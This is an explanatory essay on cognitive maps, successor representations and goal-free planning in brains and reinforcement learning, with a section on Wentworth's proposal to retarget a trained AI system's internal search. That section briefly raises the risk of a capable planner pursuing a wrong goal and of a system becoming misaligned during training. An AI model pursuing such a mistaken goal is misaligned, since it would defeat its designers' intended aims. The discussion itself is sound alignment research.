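# Do Brains Keep World Knowledge Separate from Goals? Cognitive Maps, Successor Representations and What They Suggest about Trained Networks

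## The claim that brains plan with a map that contains no goals

A cognitive map is stored knowledge of how places or situations connect, which an animal can use to plan routes it has never taken. Psychologists introduced the idea in the 1940s to explain how rats behave in mazes, and neuroscientists later tied it to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. Part of the idea's appeal is that the map can leave out goals. A street plan shows where the pharmacy and the bakery are, and the reader can use the same plan to get to either. In many accounts of animal planning, the brain likewise stores the layout of the world separately from what the animal currently wants and combines the two to plan, so the animal can pursue a new goal without a new map.

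The claim matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because training shapes an agent's behaviour without anyone writing down its goals, so nobody can look up what the agent is aiming at, or whether it is aiming at anything. If training produced an agent with a general planner and a separate goal, researchers could in principle find the goal and replace it. This design also carries a risk, because the planner would work just as well with a wrong goal. People use brains, particularly human ones, as the example because evolution also produced planners without a designer.

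### States, rewards and values

Neuroscientists usually state the claim in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent can learn to act from reward. Dolan and Dayan (2013) set out the main terms in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, such as a place in a maze, and an *action* is something it can do there. The *transition structure* specifies which states follow which after each action. The *reward function* assigns worth to each state or outcome, depending on the agent's needs (water is worth more to a thirsty animal). A *policy* is the rule or habit that determines what the agent does in each state.

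The remaining term, *value*, is the one that causes trouble. It means the total future reward the agent can expect from a state, with later reward counted for less. For an action *a* in state *s*, under the best available policy, the standard equation is:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) × [*R*(*s′*) + γ × max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

The sum runs over the possible next states *s′*, and the maximum over the actions *a′* available there. *T* is the probability that the action leads to *s′*, *R* is the reward on arrival, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. *T* is the map and contains no rewards. A new goal changes only *R*, which defines the goal but not the routes to it. *Q* combines the two, so you cannot tell from a stored *Q* alone whether an action scores well because food is close or because the food is good.

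Agents differ in which of these quantities they store. A *model-based* agent learns *T* and *R* and computes values when it needs them, while a *model-free* agent learns the values directly from experience and keeps no map. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* gives an example in which a model-based agent might know that action 1 in state 3 has a 40% chance of leading to state 4, and that arriving there brings a reward of 10. If nothing else brings reward, the action is worth 4. If the reward in state 4 then disappears, the model-based agent changes one entry and recomputes the value as 0. The model-free agent keeps the old value and goes on choosing the action until repeated unrewarded attempts lower it. *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum* gives the example of an animal that is no longer hungry. Model-based learning can adjust to that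 change at once, but model-free learning adjusts poorly. One intermediate scheme is the successor representation, a table of how often the agent can expect to visit each state from each other state under a given policy.

### Tolman's map and where it might sit in the brain

The psychologist Edward Tolman coined the term "cognitive map" in 1948 for a representation of routes, paths and relationships in the environment that an animal uses to decide where to move (Bennett, 1996, *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*). He treated the ability to take new short-cuts as the sign of such a map, partly because of anecdotes about rats that escaped from a maze and ran straight to the goal. The idea that the map contains no goals also comes from Tolman. *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation* (Crivelli-Decker, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with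 a visitor who knows the San Diego Zoo and can use one map to reach the tigers or the zebras.

John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel located the map in the hippocampus. Kubie (2014) recounts in *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map* that O'Keefe and John Dostrovsky discovered place cells in 1971. These are hippocampal neurons that fire when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. In their 1978 book, O'Keefe and Nadel argued that place cells belong to a mapping system. In a summary of the book, O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) describe the map as a set of place representations connected by rules that represent the distances and directions among them. Animals build the map by exploring. When an animal is hungry, its brain can check the map for a representation of food and, if it finds one, use the map to generate the movements that lead there.

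O'Keefe and Nadel's map records where rewards and punishments are, including food, but the animal's hunger comes from outside the map. "A map that contains no goals" therefore has to mean a map that doesn't mark which item the animal is currently after. Even this fairly narrow claim is contentious as a reading of Tolman. *Complementary Roles of Hippocampus and Medial Entorhinal Cortex in Episodic Memory* argues that a map fit for Tolman's purpose should signal the locations of current goals, and treats as unresolved the fact that early place-cell recordings revealed only where the animal was. The same recordings can thus be taken as evidence for a goal-free map or as a reason to doubt that the hippocampus holds Tolman's map at all.

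Others doubt the map itself. Bennett argued in 1996 that nobody had conclusively shown a cognitive map, in Tolman's sense or O'Keefe and Nadel's, in any animal. An animal that seems to take a short-cut might have used the path before, might have recognised a familiar landmark from a new angle and walked towards it, or might have kept track of the distance and direction it had travelled, which requires no memory of landmarks. Nautilus' *There's No Homunculus in Our Brain Who Guides Us* reports that the neuroscientist Richard Morris objects to the map metaphor because people look at maps to extract information. Whether or not the metaphor is apt, something in the brain has to extract the information, and a goal has to enter that process somewhere.

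Neuroscientists usually assign the map to the hippocampus and the neighbouring medial entorhinal cortex, and they have looked for the goal mainly at the front of the brain. The medial entorhinal cortex contains *grid cells*. According to *What do grid cells contribute to place cell firing?*, each grid cell fires at many spots, which form a triangular lattice across every environment the animal visits. Together with place cells, grid cells make a plausible coordinate system. The medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline behind the forehead, is the leading candidate for where the brain represents the goal. *A fuzzy-oscillatory model of medial prefrontal cortex control function* cites evidence that this region stores goal locations and that damage to it impairs navigation to a goal from a new starting point. The orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, seems to represent outcomes. *The why, what,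 where, when and how of goal-directed choice* describes neurons there that signal the outcome an animal could have expected at a site it did not choose.

This division is not clean. *Hippocampal-entorhinal cognitive maps and cortical motor system represent action plans* cites map-like activity in the medial prefrontal cortex of humans and monkeys, and a role for the lateral orbitofrontal cortex in building the map. On the hippocampal side, Crivelli-Decker and colleagues point out that theories of the map rely heavily on recordings from animals that were moving about at random. Because those animals had no particular destination, the recordings are poorly suited to showing the effect of goals.

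### The proposal to retarget a trained system's search

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (John Wentworth, 2022) proposes the most direct plan for exploiting a separable goal in AI. Wentworth calls it "Just Retarget the Search", where the search is whatever process inside the system finds plans. The plan assumes that a trained system will develop both an internal concept of something worth aiming it at, such as what its user intends, and a search process that accepts many different goals. Researchers with good enough interpretability tools, which help work out what a network's internal activity represents, would locate the concept and the search process, then make the concept the search's goal.

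Wentworth argues that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the target its designers chose. Choosing the target would be as hard as before. He would not trust the method on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target would be fatal. He also expects that researchers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it was still half-formed, because the system could otherwise become misaligned before they intervened.

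Readers of the post had very different ideas of what "search" meant, so Wentworth wrote a sequel the same month. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) defines a general-purpose search as a process that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that scores well on it. A route-finding algorithm is a simple example, since it accepts any start and end point. It can also call itself on parts of a problem, such as finding a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento on the way to Seattle. Wentworth thinks its usefulness for such subproblems is one reason for training to favour a search that takes its goal as an input.

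His example of such a system is Benito, who had a varied job. Within a couple of years, Benito had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, set moderation policies for a web forum and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. He did most of the tasks on Wentworth's list only once and still did them decently, so practice at each task cannot explain his performance. Wentworth concludes that people will take on nearly arbitrary goals and work out how to reach them.

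Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had already questioned the human case in the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He expected that we couldn't easily retarget an adult's search even if we understood the mechanisms of that person's brain and could edit them. Wentworth expected that we basically could, though the result would be quite unlike a human being. He conceded that most people seldom use their search and mostly "operate out of cache", relying on stored answers, but said that someone whose search had a hardwired target would pursue it single-mindedly.

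Shah then asked about the part of a person that decides which task to take on next. Retargeting would apparently have to replace that part with a fixed goal, and he asked why, if a system could work that way, training would not already have produced one with reward as the fixed goal. Wentworth replied that he would change only the outermost goal and leave the search free to set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a learned program could have this structure, but he still expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training domains, with search in a minor role, which was why he expected trouble with humans too.

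Another commenter illustrated the worry with the chess engine Stockfish. Its search could in principle serve any aim on the board, but its speed comes from specialised rules of thumb for judging whether a move is likely to win. Those rules would be useless if the aim were to maximise the number of pawns it ever has, as would its table of solved endgames. In reinforcement-learning terms, Stockfish relies largely on stored value, which depends on the old goal. Wentworth's sequel gives a partial answer, which is that many good rules of thumb depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. Straight-line distance helps with almost any road trip, and someone short of time does well to look for a free slot in the calendar first, whatever the errand. Both kinds of shortcut exist, but how much of a capable planner's skill comes from each is an open question. Anecdotes about versatile people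 cannot answer it, because they show what Benito got done and very little about how his brain did it.

### Three senses in which a goal can be separate

If a woman who walks to the bakery every morning one day needs a pharmacy that she has often passed but never entered, she can go straight there. This is *behavioural separation*, in which an animal or person pursues a new goal at once, using knowledge gained under an old one. Benito's career is evidence of this separation.

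Now suppose she carries either a street map with the pharmacy ringed in red or a folder of written directions, one sheet for every shop in town, with the destination built into each line. Her walk would look the same either way. Only the street map has *representational separation*, which in a brain means that neural activity encodes the map and the goal in different cells or along different dimensions. A dimension here is a pattern of change across many cells. The same neurons can encode both separately, as long as changing the goal shifts their joint activity in one direction and changing the place shifts it in another.

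*Causal separation* means that disturbing the goal signal leaves the map intact, and vice versa. The woman's street plan passes this test if she can rub out the red ring without harming the streets beneath it, and if a coffee stain over the streets leaves the ring legible. It fails if the red ink has soaked into the paper and rubbing it out removes the junction too, even though anyone could still tell the two colours apart.

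Behaviour is weak evidence about representation because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. O'Keefe and Nadel give the example of a rat that has learned to find food in the right arm of a T-shaped maze. The rat may be heading for a place in the room, turning right, or approaching a cue near the food. Experimenters can test for the habit of turning right by moving the start arm to the opposite side, so that a right turn leads away from the food. But this test can identify only the rat's strategy, not which cells represent the goal.

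Crivelli-Decker and colleagues trained 23 people on two virtual zoos, each with nine animals arranged in a plus sign, and then scanned the hippocampus while they planned and made journeys between the ends of the arms. The participants navigated correctly about 94% of the time, whichever animal was the goal. Yet during planning, the hippocampal activity patterns for two routes through the same zoo were more alike when the routes ended at the same animal than when they began at the same animal. Tolman explained this kind of flexible behaviour with one map for all goals, but here the goal had shaped the hippocampal activity. The effect was modest (*p* = 0.03, without correction for multiple comparisons). A scanner also pools the activity of many neurons, so the map and the goal could still have been represented by separate cells or along separate dimensions of the pattern.

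Researchers can look for such dimensions directly by recording from individual neurons. Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026), in *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, recorded from male rats that ran the same maze with its goals in different arrangements. They found that CA1, a subregion of the hippocampus, encoded the current arrangement along a dimension largely at right angles to those for position. This is representational separation, but it doesn't settle either of the other questions by itself, because an experimenter may be able to read a signal that the rest of the brain doesn't use. Testing for cause requires intervention. When Golipour and colleagues silenced the nucleus reuniens, a relay in the thalamus between the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, the goal signal in CA1 weakened. A full causal test would also check whether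 the map survives the loss of the goal signal, and whether the goal signal survives damage to the map.

Silencing a goal signal only removes a goal, but retargeting, as Wentworth proposes it, requires someone to write in a new goal that the planner can use.

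## What the successor representation separates from goals, and what it does not

A model-based planner stores only one-step transitions. Each time it compares two routes, it has to work through all the later choices, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length. The successor representation (SR), the table of expected future visits, does part of this work in advance. It contains no rewards, and an agent can combine it with its current goals, so the SR looks like a version of the goal-free map that needs less computation when the agent makes a choice. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced the SR for a slightly different purpose, to let an agent generalise between states that tend to lead to the same places.

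### How the table gives values for a new goal

The entry *M*(*s*, *s′*) is the number of visits the agent can expect to make to state *s′* if it starts in *s*, where a visit *n* steps ahead counts for γ to the power *n*. With γ = 0.9, one certain visit two steps from now counts for 0.81. Let *T* be a matrix, here a square table with a row and a column for each state, whose entry *T*(*s*, *s′*) is the probability of moving from *s* to *s′* in one step. The agent's presence in *s* counts as one visit to *s*. It then moves to some next state, and its later visits are whatever *M* lists for that state, shrunk by γ. For all states at once:

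*M* = *I* + γ*TM*

*I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and it accounts for the current visit. Moving γ*TM* to the left-hand side gives (*I* − γ*T*)*M* = *I*, and therefore:

*M* = (*I* − γ*T*)⁻¹

The sum *I* + γ*T* + γ²*T*² + … gives the same result, because *T*ⁿ gives the probabilities of where the agent will be after *n* steps.

To get values, list the reward in each state in a column *r*. Then:

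*V* = *Mr*

The value of a state is the expected number of visits to each state times the reward there, added up. If food moves from one place to another, only *r* changes, and one multiplication gives the new value of every state without any simulation of routes. (Some versions, such as the one in Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, start counting at the next state. For states with no reward of their own this just divides the values by γ, so their ranking stays the same.)

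The agent doesn't have to learn *T* first. After each step from *s* to *s′* it can adjust the row of *M* that belongs to *s*:

*M*(*s*, ·) ← *M*(*s*, ·) + α × [1ₛ + γ*M*(*s′*, ·) − *M*(*s*, ·)]

The dot stands for all the columns, 1ₛ is a row with a one in the column for *s* and zeros elsewhere, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracket is the difference between the row estimated from the latest step and the current row. Model-free agents learn values with a rule of the same form, but they accumulate reward instead of visits.

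*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) tested such an agent in a simulated maze. The agent first wandered at random and learned *M*. The experimenters then repeatedly placed it at a spot that now held a reward, without letting it walk there from anywhere else. On the next trial, its values already favored the shortest path from the starting location to the reward. A comparison agent that learned values directly, with one step of lookahead, had learned nothing about the route.

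The same agent failed when a barrier blocked its usual path. The agent discovered the barrier from the square next to it, and the learning rule corrected the row for that square. The rows for squares further back still predicted visits beyond the barrier, so the agent would have walked up to it again. A long-range table saves computation by adding up the individual steps in advance, so a change to one step leaves many entries out of date.

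### How an old goal gets into the table

The barrier problem concerns the map's knowledge of the world. There is a second problem, which concerns goals, and it comes from *T*. Where an agent goes next depends on what it does, so *T* has to average over its actions:

*T*(*s*, *s′*) = Σ π(*a* | *s*) × *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The three-argument *T* on the right is the goal-free transition structure, but π usually depends on goals because agents act to achieve them. An SR learned while an animal seeks food in one corner therefore predicts the states the animal will visit if it keeps going to that corner.

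Carvalho and colleagues illustrate how large the effect can be by comparing two policies for an agent in the same small maze. Under a random policy, the entry for one square on the way to the goal is 0.16. Under the optimal policy for that goal, the same entry is 0.66, and the entries for squares off the shortest path are exactly 0.

A smaller example shows how this affects a choice. An animal at the start can enter room L or room R. L leads to A or B, and R leads only to C. The reward is 10 at B and 6 at C, and γ = 0.9. A full planner expects to go to B from L, so it values L at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and R at 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

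Suppose the animal learned its SR while choosing at random. From L it went to A half the time and to B half the time, so *M*(*L*, *A*) and *M*(*L*, *B*) are both 0.45. The computed value of L is then 4.5, and the animal enters the wrong room. If it learned the SR while always going to A, *M*(*L*, *B*) is 0 and L appears worthless. R has the same value in every case because the animal has no choice to make there.

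| What the animal uses | 10 at B, 6 at C | 10 at B, nothing at C |
|---|---|---|
| Full planner | L = 9, R = 5.4: enters L | L = 9, R = 0: enters L |
| SR learned under random choice | L = 4.5, R = 5.4: enters R | L = 4.5, R = 0: enters L |
| SR learned while always going to A | L = 0, R = 5.4: enters R | L = 0, R = 0: cannot tell |

If the animal used to turn to B with probability *p*, the SR values L at 9*p*, so L beats R only if *p* is above 0.6. The error is also confined to the first choice, where the SR values L by the turns the animal used to make inside it rather than the turn it would make now. An A-trained animal placed inside L will turn to B, because B is worth 10 and A is worth nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would need nine trips in a row from L to B before the SR valued L above R.

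The right-hand column matters for interpreting experiments because the random-choice SR gets the answer right when there is only one reward. An animal that passes such a test might be a full planner or might have a table of this kind. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, make the same point about the common tests in which an animal takes a single action for an outcome that has lost its value. Tests with two stages of choice distinguish the two possibilities better. People often pass those too, which is a large part of why researchers have tried to repair the SR.

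The agent could recompute *M* from one-step transitions at each decision. Russek and colleagues found that this solves the barrier problem, since the corrected step then affects every row. It doesn't solve the two-room problem, because the agent still combines those transitions with its old policy. To use the policy that suits the new reward, the agent would have to consult the reward while building the map. Russek and colleagues ruled that out on anatomical grounds, because in their scheme the cortex or hippocampus builds the map and passes it to the striatum, a deeper structure that learns about reward. So in this model, the strict separation of map from goal makes the agent inflexible.

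Their working solution gives up the separation, because the agent rewrites its map to fit each new goal. Between decisions, it replays past steps and updates the table for each one as if it had then taken the best action under the new reward. In their simulation, the agent learned to head for one reward, and then a larger one appeared elsewhere. After 10,000 replayed steps, it took the shortest path to the larger one. This agent behaves like a full planner if it replays enough steps, but with too little replay it could handle only simple changes of reward, not barriers or the two-stage problem.

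An agent can learn the SR without any goal and then leave it unchanged. In *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods*, Tsurumi and Morita (2025) had a simulated agent learn its SR table while choosing actions at random. They then froze the table, and the agent learned which actions to prefer by using the table's rows as its description of each place. In an open arena, the agent learned faster with these rows than with a code that gave each place its own unit, mostly because the rows helped it choose actions. In a maze where reward and punishment swapped places, the table stayed fixed and the agent trained for 20 rewarded trials in each arrangement. The frozen table is free of any particular goal, but the agent still has to relearn its action preferences by trial and error when the goal changes, so it can't pursue a new goal at once.

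### The default representation

Piray and Daw keep a fixed table and change the way the agent reads values off it. Their model, linear reinforcement learning, builds on earlier work in control engineering. The agent has a *default policy*, such as moving at random, and pays a cost for departing from it. At each step it maximises reward minus λ times the difference between its chosen probabilities and the default ones. (The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.) This cost makes an otherwise awkward problem solvable in one pass:

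exp(*v*/λ) = *MP* exp(*r*/λ)

Here *r* lists the rewards at *terminal* states, the places where a journey can end, and *v* lists the best achievable values of all the other states, after subtracting the cost. *P* gives the probability of stepping from each non-terminal state directly to each terminal one under the default policy. *M* is now the *default representation*:

*M* = (diag(exp(−*r*ₙ/λ)) − *T*ₙ)⁻¹

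*T*ₙ holds the default probabilities of moving between non-terminal states, *r*ₙ holds the rewards or costs of passing through them, and "diag" puts a list of numbers on the diagonal of a matrix. If passing through costs nothing, the diagonal is all ones and *M* is the SR of the default policy with γ = 1. The table is therefore hardly new, and the improvement comes from the exponentials. An ordinary SR averages future rewards, whereas averaging their exponentials and then taking the logarithm gives a number close to the largest reward. A planner needs this number because it will choose the best option when it gets there.

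In the two-room example, assume that random choice is the default, λ is 1, and the cost of walking and the discount are ignored. Room L is then worth the logarithm of the average of exp(10) and exp(0), which is about 9.3, so the unused option A barely lowers its value. Room R is worth 6. The agent therefore prefers L, even though its table is built on the same random choices that gave the wrong answer with the SR.

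The method also worked in larger problems. Piray and Daw simulated a tree of decisions seven levels deep, with random penalties at every state, and the agent's average total penalty was close to the lowest possible. They present this task as one where an SR built on random choice fails. In a 10 × 10 maze, the agent found the shortest path between every pair of squares using a single stored table. They argue that with the ordinary SR "goal information, in practice, inseparably infects the map", and that their method keeps the map separate from goals.

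The penalty for taking an option that the default policy takes with probability *p* is about λ × ln(1/*p*), so it depends largely on λ. For B under random choice with λ = 1, the penalty is 0.7, which hardly matters. With λ = 20, the agent values L at only 5.6 and goes to R. The default policy matters too. If the animal has gone to A for so long that its default turns to B only 1% of the time, then even with λ = 1 the value of L drops to about 5.4, below the 6 for R. If the default never turns to B, the agent can never do so in the model, however large the reward. Piray and Daw say that the choice of default makes little difference as long as the penalty is scaled properly against the rewards, and in this example the agent's choice depends heavily on that scaling.

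A very small λ would remove most of the bias, but the agent would then have to multiply tiny numbers by enormous ones, which neurons could not do precisely because their firing rates have a limited range. Piray and Daw consider the remaining bias a strength of the model, because animals and people have habits. They trained an agent for 1,000 episodes to find a goal in one of four rooms, letting its default policy drift towards whatever it usually did. The trained agent did better than one with a random default policy when they moved the goal within the same room, but worse when they moved it to another room, because the agent kept entering the old room. A brain that works like this would have a goal-free map only to the extent that its default policy stayed free of old goals.

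The equations also assume a task in which the agent can fully control where it goes next. Piray and Daw use an approximation to extend them to tasks with random outcomes, and give a case where it fails. One option leads to a gamble with equal chances of winning or losing 10, and the agent chooses that option over a better one because it plans as though it could pick the winning outcome. Piray and Daw predicted that people would either make the same mistake or take longer to decide.

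The other restriction, which bears more directly on separation, is that goals have to be terminal states. *M* covers only nonterminal states, so the stored table already reflects which places can be goals. Changing the reward at an existing goal leaves *M* untouched, but adding a new goal changes it, because journeys can now end there. Piray and Daw derive a correction that reuses the old table and takes little computation. Still, adding a new destination to such a system would require editing the map slightly as well as the reward. Visiting several goals in sequence also takes extra work, such as treating each leg as a separate journey.

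### Successor features and a library of policies

One can also accept that every table belongs to a policy and store several of them. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2017), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed this approach for artificial agents that face many tasks in one environment. They first replace states with *features*, such as whether a step yields food or water. If φ lists the features of a step and *w* says how much the agent currently wants each one, the reward is φ · *w*, the sum of each feature times its weight. Thirst, for example, raises the weight on water. The *successor features* ψ of an action are the total amounts of each feature the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy, with later amounts discounted as before. The action's value is then:

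*Q*(*s*, *a*) = ψ(*s*, *a*) · *w*

ψ is the SR with features in place of states, and it has the same weakness, since it depends on the policy. Barreto and colleagues therefore have the agent keep one set of successor features for each policy it has learned. Given a new *w*, the agent evaluates every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. They call this *generalised policy improvement*. They proved that, if the stored values are accurate, the agent does at least as well from every state as the best of its stored policies would. It can do better than all of them because it can follow different policies in different parts of the environment.

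In the two-room example, an animal that has stored only the policies "go to A" and "go to C" values L at 0 and R at 5.4, so it goes to R. If it also once learned to go to B, that policy gives L a value of 9, and the animal correctly goes to L immediately. With one stored policy for each of the three end points, it chooses correctly however the rewards are arranged. Three policies are easy to store, but an agent in a town with a thousand shops would need many more, unless policies for similar errands worked well enough.

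Barreto and colleagues have a second theorem about similar errands. If the agent has optimal policies for several old tasks, its loss on a new one, compared with the best possible policy, is at most:

2/(1 − γ) × (φₘₐₓ × *d* + ε)

φₘₐₓ is the size of the largest feature list, *d* is the distance between the new *w* and the nearest old one, and ε is the error in the stored values. The guarantee gets weaker as the new goal gets further from anything the agent has pursued before. It can also be very loose. Suppose an agent has a policy for a reward of 10 at A and now finds the 10 at B. With γ = 0.9, the bound allows a loss of about 283, when the whole reward is only 10. For a modest change in how much the agent wants something it already knows how to get, the bound can be informative. It says almost nothing about a wholly new goal.

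The designer also has to find features from which the agent can build its rewards. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) later relaxed this requirement somewhat by showing that some guarantees hold even for tasks whose rewards the features cannot express exactly. Madarasz (2019) takes another approach in *Better transfer learning with inferred successor maps*, where the agent infers the current task context. This improved transfer whether or not anything signalled that the rewards had changed.

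Carvalho and colleagues describe libraries in which a single network replaces the separate tables. It takes a description of a policy as input and returns the successor features for that policy, so it can generalise to policies it was never trained on. Designers often use the task's own weights *w* as that description, so the goal enters twice, once to select the predictions and once to evaluate them. An engineer could still swap the goal by changing an input. But the predictions would change with the goal, so easy retargeting doesn't require a goal-free map.

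### Telic states

All of these proposals take the list of states, or at least of features, as given. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue instead that an animal's goal determines which differences its description of the world includes, so it has no neutral description to which it then adds a goal. For example, someone trying to cross a busy road needs to represent the crossing and the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to represent which vehicles are taxis and whether they are free. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who argued that people class various objects as cups because all of them serve the purpose of drinking.

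Their formal version starts from *experiences*, which are sequences of observations and actions. In a given environment each policy makes some experiences more likely than others, and so produces a probability distribution over them. A goal is a ranking of these distributions. A *telic state* (from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose) is a set of distributions that the goal ranks as equally good. In symbols:

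*S*(*g*) = Δ(*H*)/~*g*

*H* is the set of all finite experiences, and Δ(*H*) is the set of probability distributions over them. Dividing by ~*g* groups together the distributions that goal *g* treats as equivalent. If someone only wants to reach the park, all six routes from home belong to one telic state. If she also wants coffee on the way, the routes split into two telic states, depending on whether they pass her favourite café.

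A telic state therefore differs from a state in the SR, because it is a class of ways of behaving rather than somewhere the agent can be. When the goal is to maximise reward, which the theory allows as a special case, the classes are levels of expected reward. We should expect these to change with the goal, since value does too. The theory would threaten the idea of a separate map only if it showed that the agent's knowledge of the environment also depends on its goal.

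The two-room example suggests that an animal that groups routes into telic states still needs some goal-free knowledge. Suppose the animal wants only to reach B. Going to A and going to C are equally useless, so they fall into the same telic state. Then food appears at C. If the animal had stored only its telic states, it could not tell which route had become useful. To regroup the routes, it needs a record of where each one ends. Similarly, the woman who decides she wants coffee must already know which routes pass the café.

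Amir and colleagues do provide for such a record. They assume that "the agent maintains a fixed model of its environment" and set aside how it learns one. In their equations, the probability of an experience is the probability that the environment produces each observation multiplied by the probability that the policy produces each action. The goal then determines how experiences rank. The first factor serves as a transition structure, and the equations do not make it depend on the goal.

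Their claims about flexibility are also fairly modest. They suggest that an agent with telic states might adapt more easily when a reward moves, "if the underlying goal remains the same", which excludes the harder case where the animal wants something else. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) gives an example of shifting goals. An agent takes 30 random steps along a line from position 0 and wants to finish in a region around +2 while avoiding one around −2. It can tell policies apart only if their chances of success differ by at least 0.1, and it can change its policy by only a limited amount at a time. When the good region moves to +2.5, the agent can no longer reach it with one permitted change. The algorithm adds an intermediate target that the agent can reach first, and from there the agent can reach the moved region.

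The example shows how a limited agent can benefit from redrawing its categories. But the agent's goal stays much the same throughout, and the algorithm finds the intermediate target using a known formula for where each policy is likely to end up. That formula does not change when the region moves.

The more plausible part of the theory is about limited memory. No animal can record every difference between one street and the next, and its goals are a sensible guide to which ones are worth recording. But if goals alone determined what an animal recorded, its map would contain only what had mattered to it while it was learning. It couldn't use that map for a new goal that depended on anything else, even if its brain kept the map and goals completely separate. For example, a woman who walks to the bakery every morning can go straight to the pharmacy only if she noticed where it was on days when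 she didn't need it.

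## Behaviour when the reward or the route changes

In the 1920s, psychologists began to test whether rats learn things they have no use for yet. A typical maze was a series of junctions, each with one arm that led onwards and one that was a blind alley. Once a day the experimenter put a hungry rat in at the start, counted the blind alleys it entered and let it eat at the far end. Over the days, the rat entered fewer blind alleys. Many psychologists believed that food caused this learning by strengthening the responses that came just before it, a principle known as the law of effect. If they were right, a rat that ran the maze without finding food at the end should have learned nothing.

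### Rats that explored before there was food

Hugh Blodgett tested this in 1929 in a maze with six junctions. One group of rats found food at the end from the first day. A second group first found food there on the third day and a third group on the seventh. Before that, they were fed later in their home cages. Their errors hardly fell while the maze held no food, but dropped sharply once they had eaten there. Blodgett called this *latent learning*, meaning learning that does not yet show in the animal's behaviour.

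Tolman and Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930, using a maze with 14 junctions over 17 days. They fed one group of rats in the maze every day, never fed a second group there, and fed a third there only from day 11. The error curves in Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent Learning* show that the third group made far fewer errors on day 12, after a single meal in the maze. From then on, it made slightly fewer errors than the group fed there every day. The rats that never found food in the maze also improved slightly over the 17 days.

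Postman's (1947) review of the dispute, *Present Status of the Law of Effect*, explains why this was a problem for the law. One meal normally improves performance far less than this, so much of the learning must have happened on the days without food. Defenders of the law could reply that exploring is itself rewarding, but the psychologist Robert Leeper pointed out that such a reward should strengthen exploring, whereas these rats ran to the goal with few errors as soon as there was food.

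Blodgett's result was less solid than it looked. Postman notes that most repetitions confirmed it, but a then-recent one by Reynolds did not. Philip Jensen (1957) writes in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* that Reynolds's repetition also showed the learning was not truly latent, because the unfed rats were already improving at avoiding blind alleys. Jensen adds that the design has no good control group. Rats that eat in the maze from the first trial differ from the others in hunger and knowledge of the maze when the comparison begins, and running the controls through another maze could teach them habits that interfere with the test.

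Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale offered an explanation that doesn't require a map. Clark Hull, the leading defender of the law of effect, held that the strength of a response is roughly habit multiplied by drive. Suppose that unrewarded running leaves a rat with a habit of 3 for the correct arm and 2 for the blind alley, perhaps because getting stuck is unpleasant. With a drive of 1, the responses differ by only 1, and the rat makes many errors. Once the rat has eaten in the maze, the maze itself arouses an appetite for food. If that raises the drive to 5, the difference grows to 5 and the errors fall abruptly. In this account, food amplifies a weak policy the rat already has, and the rat knows nothing about where the arms lead.

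Jensen tested how much of the effect depends on blind alleys. In his first experiment, with 21 rats, one group explored a maze with blind alleys for six hours over two days while the controls stayed in a smaller maze. When he put food in the large maze, the explorers did better than the controls. In a second experiment he blocked off the blind alleys during exploration, and the advantage disappeared. It was also absent in a third, where the maze was a honeycomb of connected paths with no blind alleys. Jensen concluded that exploring rats grow tired of dead ends and learn to avoid them. I think the third result is harder to reconcile with a cognitive map than the second, because rats that knew the honeycomb should have been able to use that knowledge. In the second experiment, the explorers had never seen the blind alleys they met in the test.

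Even taken at face value, the maze results are little evidence that rats form a map. These mazes had one correct path, so a rat needed only to prefer the correct turn at each junction. Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and found that they persistently overstate the case by telling students that latent learning proved reward unnecessary for learning, and that only a cognitive map can explain it.

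In a stronger test, the animal has to take a route it has never used. In the 1940s, Tolman and two colleagues trained 56 rats to reach food by a long runway with an S-shaped bend, then blocked the runway and offered a choice of new paths. This "sunburst" maze became one of the best-known arguments for cognitive maps. But a lamp behind the food was the only light in the room, so a rat could have headed in the right direction by walking towards the light. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), a meta-analysis of the experiment and its repetitions, found that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of shortcutting. Rats may well take shortcuts in other settings, but the sunburst experiment is now only weak evidence for cognitive maps.

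### Food that thirsty rats passed by

The bakery customer who goes straight to a pharmacy uses something she noticed while she wanted bread. Psychologists tried to reproduce this by letting rats come across food or water they didn't need at the time, and got contradictory results.

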